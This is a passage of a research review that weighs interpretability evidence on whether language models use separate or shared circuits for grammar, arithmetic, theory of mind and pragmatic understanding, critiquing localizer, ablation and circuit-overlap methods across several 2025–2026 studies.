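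The same overlap can go with very different levels of faithfulness, because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends on how much each one contributes. Suppose the circuits for two tasks have 100 connections each and share 20, an overlap of 0.11. In one of the tasks, 20 strong connections contribute 3% of the performance each, and the other 80 contribute 0.5% each. The other task's circuit would recover 60% of that performance if the shared connections are the strong ones, but only 10% if they are weak ones. This example is simplified, since real contributions don't just add up and a single missing connection can break a chain.

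Overlap tests whether grammatical tasks use the same parts of the model, and is the closest equivalent to the brain-imaging evidence. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the parts used for one grammatical task are enough to perform another. Hanna and colleagues consider both measures valid. In the published version, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026), they infer that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every task needs all of them.

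The scores support that only modestly. In the example with preferences of 0.6 and −0.6, a faithfulness of 0.11 means a preference of −0.47, so the borrowed circuit would still strongly favour the wrong verb. The shared mechanisms may also be narrower than grammar. Three of the five formal tasks depend on matching words in number or gender, so a mechanism for agreement could explain much of the grouping.

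Neither measure shows whether a model's reasoning depends on the components it uses for grammar. To find out, researchers have to disable those components and test the model on reasoning tasks.

### The "language network" and the objection to it

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a localizer from neuroscience. They showed each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They treated each number in the stream at each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They defined the model's "language network" as the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words.

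In ten models, the team set these units to zero and tested grammar and general language understanding. Zeroing the most selective 0.125% of units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% zeroed, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but completed the saying correctly when the team zeroed random units instead. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. A similar localizer for reasoning, which contrasts hard and easy arithmetic, gave the expected result in only three of ten models.

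Hanna and colleagues object that the method may have found outlier neurons. These can have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer selected them, setting them to zero would damage everything the model does, including language. The comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

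The objection is less convincing when applied to how the localizer selects units than to what happens when researchers zero them. The localizer ranks units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of variability. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would multiply both quantities by 20 and leave the statistic unchanged, so large activations alone don't get a unit selected. But the localizer would select an outlier that consistently responds more to sentences, and zeroing that unit could cause general damage.

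Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a similar localizer and checked for outliers in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025). They compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, in seven models. For each phenomenon, the units they found using half of the sentences overlapped by 63–95% with those they found using the other half. When they randomly divided only grammatical sentences into two fake conditions, the overlap was 1%. If the method had always selected the same outliers, the overlap would have been high in this control too. However, the control could have missed outliers that react to anything unusual.

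Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on the same phenomenon by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The loss for selected units ranged from 0.8% in DeepSeek to 20.9% in Gemma. The selected units also mattered more than random ones when the team used mean ablation instead of zeroing. These results make it unlikely that outliers explain the grammar units. AlKhamissi and colleagues' contrast between sentences and non-words would need the same checks.

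The results for the 67 phenomena also suggest that grammar is only partly a single ability inside these models. Different kinds of agreement shared 15–23% of their selected units with each other, but only 6–8% with other phenomena. Phenomena that linguists group under quantifiers or irregular forms shared very few units with each other. No model had a unit that ranked in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. These results fit the low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found between formal tasks, and they make agreement a better candidate for a shared mechanism than grammar as a whole.

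AlKhamissi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the pattern seen in aphasia, where reasoning survives the loss of language. They note that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails any task presented in words. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, their models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. Ablating neurons for physical reasoning led the models to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. But they had found the language neurons with narrow contrasts, such as singular against plural, so their result suggests that reasoning can survive faulty agreement, not that it can survive without any language processing.

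### The same sums with and without calculation

Grammar tasks and reasoning tasks usually differ in wording as well as in the ability they require. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) separates wording from ability by giving models the same arithmetic expressions with different instructions. In one task the model calculates 2 * 1 + 3, and in another it calculates "two times one plus three". In two other tasks it only converts the symbols into words or the words into symbols. An earlier study by the same researchers, *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025), measured how far apart activations for language and arithmetic lie, but distances can't show what a model uses to perform a task.

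The new study found a circuit for each task in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, keeping the top 2.5% of connections. Circuits for different tasks generally overlapped little. Overlap was relatively high between the two calculation tasks, although one uses digits and the other words, and between the two conversion tasks. It was lower between calculation and conversion tasks, although the expressions were the same. Overlap therefore seems to depend more on the ability a task requires than on the form of the input.

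The faithfulness scores are less clear. In Qwen3-8B, the calculation circuit recovers 0.60 of the model's performance on its own task, 0.53 on the sums in words and 0.40 on converting symbols to words. The circuit for converting symbols to words recovers 0.98 on its own task and 0.48 on calculation, which is 80% of the calculation circuit's score. Kisako and colleagues suggest that conversion needs less than 2.5% of the connections, so the circuit includes some that are irrelevant to conversion. When they used the smallest circuits that recover 85% of performance, conversion circuits scored lower on other tasks.

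To compare arithmetic with grammar, the team included three tasks like those of Hanna and colleagues: subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and categories of things. The cross-task faithfulness figures below average the team's scores for these three tasks and the two calculation tasks.

| Model | Linguistic circuits on other linguistic tasks | Linguistic circuits on calculation | Calculation circuits on linguistic tasks | Calculation circuits on the other calculation task |
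|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Calculation circuits are nearly useless for the linguistic tasks, as expected if grammar and reasoning are separate abilities. But in the three Qwen models, linguistic circuits do about as well on calculation as on other linguistic tasks. Only Llama clearly shows the expected pattern in both directions. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits are largely separate, but the averages support this much better for calculation circuits than for linguistic ones.

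Linguistic circuits may do fairly well on calculation only because almost any circuit does. In Qwen3-8B, even the circuit for finding which part of an expression to calculate first recovers 0.24 on calculation. The team suggests that a few connections with large effects may support several tasks, like Hanna and colleagues' MLP backbone. Testing circuits containing only these shared connections would show how much of the 0.25 is related to grammar.

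Kisako and colleagues also looked for a mechanism that handles structure in both arithmetic and language. In one task, the model must identify the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5". In another, it must identify the head word of the lowest constituent in sentences such as "many students study", where the answer is "students" because "many" belongs with it. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuit recovers 0.14 on the sentence task and the sentence circuit recovers 0.18 on the arithmetic task, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 on their own tasks. This is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the tasks may not require one. A model can find the number before the multiplication sign, or tell an adjective from an adverb, without working out the structure of the whole expression or sentence.

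### How much of the division the internal evidence supports

The best-supported claim about the division is that a model can have much of the machinery for calculation without the machinery for grammar. Whether the reverse is true remains uncertain until researchers know how much an arbitrary circuit would recover. For other functional abilities, Hanna and colleagues' low cross-task scores and the ablations in larger models both favour some separation.

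The idea that formal competence is a single ability has much less support. An average BLiMP score can still be a good summary of how grammatical a model's sentences are, but it appears to reflect several mechanisms, of which the one for agreement is the clearest. Functional competence has no common circuit either, which is consistent with Mahowald and colleagues' account because they never proposed one.

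The circuits reveal little about why early models were fluent but reasoned badly. Researchers can find a circuit only for something a model does reasonably well, so Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that their models could mostly do and left out social reasoning, which the models generally did poorly. The ten tasks also don't cover the failures that originally motivated the division between grammar and reasoning, such as errors in long sums and invented facts. If those failures came from a lack of separate mechanisms, models that reason better should also have more separate circuits. Comparing circuits in the same model before and after training that improves its reasoning would test this.

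## Reasoning about other minds and understanding implied meaning

Mahowald and colleagues count understanding other people among the functional abilities, but Hanna and colleagues left it out of their circuit study. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. It may be necessary for pragmatic understanding, which means grasping what someone means beyond the literal meaning of their words. For example, a couple driving to a wedding get stuck in traffic, and one of them sighs, "Great, we'll be early." A listener who considers what the speaker knows will recognise the irony. Imaging studies suggest that the two abilities use overlapping areas of the human brain.

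Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, investigated whether language models use shared mechanisms for reasoning about other minds and understanding implied meaning. They compared the scores of 48 models and then ablated units in 20 of them, which makes the behavioural and internal evidence unusually easy to compare.

### Three tests on the scores of 48 models

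The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions from 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The team measured general language ability with BLiMP and with SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Average accuracy on theory of mind correlated with average accuracy on pragmatics at 0.68, so the two are related across these models. The correlation isn't remarkably high, since Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 between benchmarks of all kinds. Scale could be a common cause here too.

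The second test used Bayesian beta regression, which is designed for quantities between 0 and 1. It predicted each model's accuracy on each dataset from the model's family, size and training, and from whether the dataset tested theory of mind or pragmatics. The kind of dataset made no credible difference, meaning that the 95% interval for its effect (−0.74 to 0.67) included 0. The team had predicted this, reasoning that the kind of dataset shouldn't matter if the two abilities share mechanisms.

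However, the regression only tests whether one group of datasets is harder on average, and two unrelated abilities can produce equal averages. The interval is also wide. Such regressions normally use a log-odds scale, where a difference of 0.7 raises accuracy from 60% to 75%.

The third test is more informative. The team predicted each model's pragmatic accuracy from its size, its type of training, and either its theory-of-mind accuracy or its general language accuracy. Using theory-of-mind accuracy gave clearly better predictions on held-out data. Grammar and basic sentence comprehension, as measured by these two datasets, are therefore unlikely to fully explain the correlation.

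The comparison favoured theory of mind in some ways. Its score averages 22 datasets, while the language score averages only two and may be less reliable. Many of the theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets also consist of short stories with questions, whereas BLiMP compares single sentences. The regression recorded model size only as small, medium or large, so size differences within each category could still have affected the results. Comparing theory of mind with an arithmetic or general reasoning score would have been a harder test, because that score could have predicted pragmatic accuracy just as well.

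The definitions of the two abilities also overlap. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a framework that divides theory of mind into seven aspects, one of which is understanding irony, humour and lies. In one of their theory-of-mind datasets, the task is to judge whether someone in a story has made an inappropriate remark.

The framework also gives some evidence that theory of mind isn't uniform. The team tried all 128 combinations of the seven aspects as predictors of accuracy on the theory-of-mind datasets. Perception, which covers what a character has or hasn't seen, helped most. It mainly sets apart questions about agents' properties and about where a character will look for an object that someone has moved.

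### Localizers built from 1,400 stories

To find the relevant units inside models, the team adapted localizers that had worked in brain-imaging studies. A common localizer contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Both involve a mistaken representation of the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. The team built four sets of contrasts.

| Set | Stories that require theory of mind | Comparison stories |
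|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs, frustrated desires | Outdated photographs, descriptions of people, descriptions of things, mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive remarks, ironic remarks | Literal remarks, irrelevant remarks |
| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a money game acted as they did | How much money the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | Whether it was permissible to put someone in danger knowingly | Whether an action that accidentally harmed the person who did it was a good idea |

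GPT-5, which was not among the models tested, wrote 100 stories for each of the 14 types, using examples based on the original studies. For each story, the team recorded every unit's activation at the last token before the answer. They then compared the two groups of stories with a t-test, as in the language localizer. They selected units with a significant difference, up to 1% of all units, ranking them by the size of the difference in either direction. The selection can therefore include units that are less active when a story requires theory of mind.

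The team made eight localizers in this way. Five pool all the stories on each side of the contrast, with one localizer for each of the four sets and one for all four together. The other three are stricter, because they score each unit by its weakest contrast between any type of theory-of-mind story and any type of comparison story. One of these uses LatentBeliefs, one uses CommunicativeIntent, and one combines the two.

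The team then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on 19 to 24 of the theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets on which it had done better than chance. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest differences between the two groups of stories.

### Six predictions and their results

If theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms, ablating the selected units should harm both more than ablating the control units does, while leaving basic language ability largely intact. The table gives the results averaged over all models and localizers, again probably on the log-odds scale.

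| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation lowers theory-of-mind accuracy | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| It does so more than the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| Ablation lowers pragmatic accuracy | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| It does so more than the control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Ablation doesn't lower basic language accuracy | 0.13 (loss) | −0.10 to 0.35 | Yes, but uncertain |
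| Ablation harms pragmatics more than basic language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

Most of the damage wasn't specific to the selected units. Theory-of-mind accuracy fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control, so the control ablation must have lowered it by about 0.19. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, a loss of 0.25 is between 5 and 6 percentage points, and the extra 0.06 is little more than 1 point. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeroing can do general harm, and the size of the control losses suggests that it did here.

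The "yes" for basic language in the table is also uncertain. The interval extends to 0.35, so the data are compatible with a loss as large as the 0.30 for pragmatics. The last prediction is the direct test of whether the damage to pragmatics goes beyond a general loss of language ability, and it failed.

The averages also hide large differences between localizers. In the next table, an asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes 0.

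| Localizer | Theory-of-mind loss | Excess over control | Pragmatics loss | Excess over control | Basic language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59* | 0.49* | 0.58* | 0.50* | 0.36* |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34* | 0.27* | 0.39* | 0.22* | 0.20 |
| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.26* | 0.14 | 0.36* | 0.15* | 0.18 |
| All four sets | 0.22* | −0.05 | 0.29* | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19* | −0.11 | 0.16* | −0.08 | 0.08 |
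| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14* | −0.05 | 0.23* | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.14* | −0.04 | 0.21* | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16* | −0.13* | 0.03 |

Of the eight localizers, only GameBeliefs and the two versions of LatentBeliefs did more damage than their controls. GameBeliefs had the largest effects, but it also credibly harmed basic language, so its units aren't specific to social reasoning. None of the eight harmed pragmatics credibly more than basic language.

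Tsvilodub and colleagues find it puzzling that CommunicativeIntent failed, since it is the set closest to pragmatics. The answer options may explain the failure. Every story in this set ends with the same question, whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for the theory-of-mind stories and "literal" or "meaningless" for the others, so the localizer could have picked units that only help produce one of these words. The units are concentrated in the last layers, which would fit this explanation.

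GameBeliefs may have a similar problem. In its published example, the answer to the theory-of-mind question is a reason ("Nora is trying to cheat him"), while the answer to the comparison question is an amount of money.

### Does the localizer method work at all?

The main challenge to this method is *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their theory-of-mind localizer contrasted 10 false-belief stories with 10 false-photograph stories, and their mathematics localizer contrasted 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones.

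The team zeroed the top 1% of units from each localizer, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, repeating the random selection 15 times. They tested the theory-of-mind localizer on three false-belief benchmarks with 231 to 686 questions each, and the mathematics localizer on three benchmarks of mathematical and visual reasoning. Zeroing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top ones.

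Jamaa and colleagues also found that zeroing the mathematics units lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did. If the localizers had isolated separate abilities, zeroing the theory-of-mind units should have lowered accuracy more.

The result for the bottom units is less damaging than it looks. Jamaa and colleagues define the bottom units as those with the lowest t-values, including negative ones. A unit with a t-value of −5 distinguishes the two groups of stories just as well as one with +5, so the bottom units are not a neutral control. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoid this problem by using control units with t-values near 0. But the top units in the 2025 study did no better against random units, and the definition of the bottom units can't explain that.

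The small number of stories may be a better explanation. Suppose a unit's average activation differs between the two groups by half a standard deviation. With 10 stories in each group, we would expect a t-value of only about 1.1. Even if no unit distinguished the groups, the top 1% would have t-values above about 2.5 by chance. Many of the selected units could therefore have been selected by chance. LatentBeliefs has 200 theory-of-mind stories and 400 comparison stories, which raises the expected t-value to about 5.8. The mathematics localizer had 10 times as many items as the theory-of-mind localizer, so it may have found important units more reliably, whatever those units do.

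Jamaa and colleagues call for larger and more varied sets of stories, and Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute their more positive results partly to having them. But in their own table, ablating the units selected by the localizer that used all 1,400 stories did no more damage than ablating control units. The MoralIntent units distinguished new stories from the same set in at least nine of ten cross-validation rounds, but ablating them also did no more harm than the control. More stories give a more precise estimate of which units respond to a contrast, but they can't guarantee that a model uses those units or that the contrast captures the intended ability.

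Jamaa and colleagues also averaged activations over the whole story and had models answer with a letter, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues used only the last token's activations and compared the probabilities of the answers. Repeating the newer study with random samples of 10 stories would show how much the number of stories matters. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't try a mathematics localizer, so their study doesn't address the finding that mathematics units matter more for theory of mind.

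### Tracking objects instead of minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on analogical reasoning and on entity tracking, with questions about what a box contains. For most localizers, including the three that beat their controls, ablation harmed entity tracking more than anything else. Its effects on analogies were smaller or less consistent.

No one in the box task has beliefs or desires, so "theory of mind" may be the wrong label for the selected units. They could serve a more general ability to keep track of who is present, what has happened and where things are. Understanding stories about beliefs and implied meaning requires this ability, but judging the grammar of a single sentence hardly does. Losing it could therefore explain the main pattern of losses without any mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

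Tracking a situation might still be one component of theory of mind. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that a model reading a story links each character with an object and the object's state. When a question mentions the character and the object, the model looks back to find the matching link and retrieves the state. On this account, tracking beliefs is entity tracking with an extra entry for the character.

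The order in which models learn the two abilities supports the same conclusion. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved versions of the Olmo2 and Pythia models from different points in training on 192 short passages in which one character moves an object, with or without another character seeing it. The largest Olmo2 model, with 13 billion parameters, generally learned to report where the object was before it learned to predict where a character with a false belief would look, and it was more accurate at reporting the object's location.

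But the same model could identify who had moved the object and not who had first put it in place. It also tended to choose the object's old location when a question began with "Marta thinks", even if Marta had moved it herself. The word "thinks" evidently pushed it towards a false-belief answer. Some correct answers on false-belief tests may therefore come from this cue rather than from tracking what a character knows.

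Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, give the most direct evidence for a mechanism that isn't specific to minds. They compared three kinds of problem:

- Alice sees a food truck on one street, and its owner moves it after she has driven away. Where would she look for it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before the owner moves it. Where is the truck in the photograph?
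- A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case, a belief, a photograph or a copy of a list stays the same after the thing it represents has changed. In the matching problems, the record is up to date because Alice sees the move, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program creates a second name for the same list instead of a copy. The team swapped the output of each attention head between matched problems and measured how far this shifted the model's answer. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the effects across all 1,920 heads correlated at 0.76 between the belief and photograph problems and at 0.90 between the belief and Python problems.

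The team then took 22 heads important for beliefs and calculated how their outputs differ between outdated and up-to-date representations. Adding this difference to the heads' outputs on belief problems should push the model towards the other answer. When the difference came from belief problems, it shifted the gap between the two answers' raw scores by 20.9 points more than a random change of the same size. The difference from photograph problems shifted the gap by 23.2 points, and the one from Python problems by 15.6. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On Python problems, for example, the difference from belief problems had 36% of the effect of the difference from Python problems.

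This finding casts doubt on the standard contrast between false beliefs and false photographs. If a model handles both with the same heads, the contrast cancels out much of what the model uses to answer false-belief questions. The units that remain may respond to mentions of people or to the wording of the question. Most of the comparison stories in LatentBeliefs are not about photographs, which may be why its pooled version still found units that matter. The strict version, which requires units to respond differently to beliefs and photographs, had somewhat smaller effects, but the difference between the versions wasn't credible.

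Sahin and colleagues don't rule out mechanisms specific to beliefs. They used three simple story templates and one program template, and did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs. Han and colleagues found some evidence of specifically social mechanisms, since interfering with social-reasoning neurons harmed performance on other social tasks more than on tasks in other domains.

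The evidence so far makes it plausible that theory of mind and pragmatic understanding share mechanisms in these models, but not that the shared mechanisms are specific to reasoning about minds. Researchers could check this by ablating the LatentBeliefs units and using the passages from Rivière and colleagues to test whether the model can tell both where a character thinks the object is and where it really is. If accuracy falls equally on both questions, the units would be better described as tracking the situation.

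## Whether circuits are stable and specific enough to serve as a check

Much of the internal evidence so far comes from comparing the neurons, units or connections that matter most for one task with those that matter most for another. Such a comparison is a poor check on a capability estimate if the components identified change with every new batch of examples, or are much the same for any task. Psychologists apply similar standards to tests, checking whether people get similar results when they take a test twice and whether the test separates the intended ability from others. Two studies from 2026 apply these standards to circuits.

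### Components recur, neurons are specific

Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", finding the indirect object of a sentence, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. They used both EAP-IG and relevance patching to build circuits, some from whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and others from single MLP neurons.

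They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, consisting of the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. They then calculated two measures:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

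If the circuit for an average example has 70 components and 60 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse is 86%. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the specificity gap is 30 points. A gap of 0 would mean that ablating the other circuits lowers accuracy on addition as much, on average, as ablating the addition circuit. The table also shows how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating random units of the same type, as a share of normal accuracy.

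| Units | Method | Median reuse | Loss beyond random units | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

Mostly the same components matter across examples of a task, but they also matter for the other tasks. The neurons that matter vary more between examples and are more specific to the task. The type of ablation makes little difference, since mean ablation gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

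The lack of specificity among components is partly due to how few there are. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 components, 26 of them MLPs, so a circuit made of the top 10% contains about 24. The circuit EAP-IG found for addition consists almost entirely of MLPs. Any two circuits made of 24 of the same 26 MLPs share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85. Ablating such a circuit switches off nearly every MLP in the model, so it would be surprising if the model could still do any task. The small gap therefore doesn't show that addition and science questions depend on the same mechanism.

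Addition also shows that components can be specific to a task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. They found nothing comparable for the other five tasks.

Low reuse among neurons may also have a harmless explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features, which are patterns that a second network learns to extract from the activations. Features were about as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more. Ablating the 256 features that most indirect-object sentences had in common left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each sentence's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the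 name differ from sentence to sentence. A model could follow the same procedure for every sentence and still use different features for "Alice" and "Bob".

### Different methods, different circuits

The choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Overlaps are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different methods.

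The result is reversed for neurons. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped at 0.16, while circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. Neuron circuits therefore also depend on the method, but they retain more information about the task.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Even a single method can find different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models continue a sequence of words that had begun to repeat. After "A B C D … A B C", the right answer is "D". The rule is the same for any words, so the team varied only how common the words were in the training data. They drew three sets of words for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, then found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,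 which gave 75 circuits.

They found the circuits with ACDC, a method that tries replacing the activation on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the model's output hardly changes. The circuits looked partly specialised, because in every model two circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable.

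To find out whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appear in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other bands / improvement on the same band

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. If these connections did something that only rare words require, they would not help with common words, and transfer efficiency would be near 0. The same number of random connections added only 1 point.

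| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Improvement on own band (points) | Improvement on other bands (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

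Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They suggest that the model has several routes for the same computation and that small differences in the input determine which ones ACDC keeps. In all models but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Factor analysis has a similar problem, because rotated factors fit the data equally well.

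The team also swapped activations between sequences from different bands. If the model then gives the other sequence's answer, it stores the answer in the same form for both bands. The four larger models gave the other sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as often as swaps within a band. But the swaps worked best in late layers, including the last layer in two models. The answer is largely determined by then, so the swaps reveal little about how the model computed it.

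A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, with word length matched across bands, found transfer efficiencies of 94–99% between bands. Only one of the five models did reliably better on the band its circuit came from, by 1.9 points.

### Would the tests notice a real difference?

To make sure their method could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule the model has to use. One rule is to copy a token from the prompt, and the other is to look up the last token in a table memorised during training, ignoring the tokens in between.

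Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The team then searched for circuits in these six models with the same method as before. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other (transfer efficiency was −6%).

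This check shows that the method finds a difference where one exists, as Cronbach and Meehl's account of failed predictions requires. But it is an easy case, because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLPs, whereas two forms of reasoning might share all but a few steps. In the copying study, the team estimates that it could have missed advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The team also treated each connection as a single unit at all positions in the text, so it could have missed differences between positions.

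Two of the study's findings affect how to interpret faithfulness scores in other work. In the largest model, the universal core reached about 12% accuracy with only its own connections kept, and about 97% with every outgoing connection of its components kept. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the test keeps connections outside it. Larger circuits also transfer better. In the same model, circuits for rarer words were larger and reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. A reader unaware of the size difference might conclude that handling rare words includes everything needed for common ones.

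### Which claims rest on overlap alone

These results weaken claims that rest only on how many parts two tasks share. An overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks and between two circuits for the same task. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different bands have an overlap of 0.366, which is little evidence of different mechanisms because two circuits for the same band reach only 0.385. Li and Subramani's component circuits have an average overlap of 0.56 across tasks as different as addition and science questions, so a score of that size is little evidence of a common mechanism.

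Findings can also be compared with those from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that probes, feature extraction and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each finding as a statistical estimate with a margin of error and testing it against specific alternatives.

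In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) propose that models use the same mechanism to evaluate a text whether they then rate it from 1 to 5 or answer yes or no. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits for any two of their five grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. Li and Subramani found similar overlap between unrelated tasks, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and additional tests are valuable.

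Feldhus and colleagues ablated the parts shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits, and grading collapsed. Accuracy on clinical questions also fell, from 78% to 48% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 79% to 18% in Gemma-3-12B. Ablating random parts instead reduced it to 20% in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% in Gemma-3-12B. The shared mechanism is therefore fairly specific to grading in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen2.5-7B result may be too favourable, because random sets can include early MLPs on which everything depends, while the grading mechanism lies in later layers.

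The table sorts the main claims about shared and separate abilities by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Units | Evidence beyond overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of agreement share a mechanism (Kryvosheieva and colleagues) | Units from a localizer | None for the sharing, since the ablations tested each phenomenon with its own units |
| Language, formal, physical and social reasoning are largely separate (Han and colleagues) | Neurons | Ablation across tasks, without random neurons as a control |
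| Grammar is separate from functional abilities (Hanna and colleagues) | Connections | Cross-task faithfulness |
| Calculation is separate from grammar (Kisako and colleagues) | Connections | Cross-task faithfulness, clear in only one direction |
| Theory of mind and pragmatics share a mechanism (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Units from a localizer | Ablation, only slightly worse than the control |
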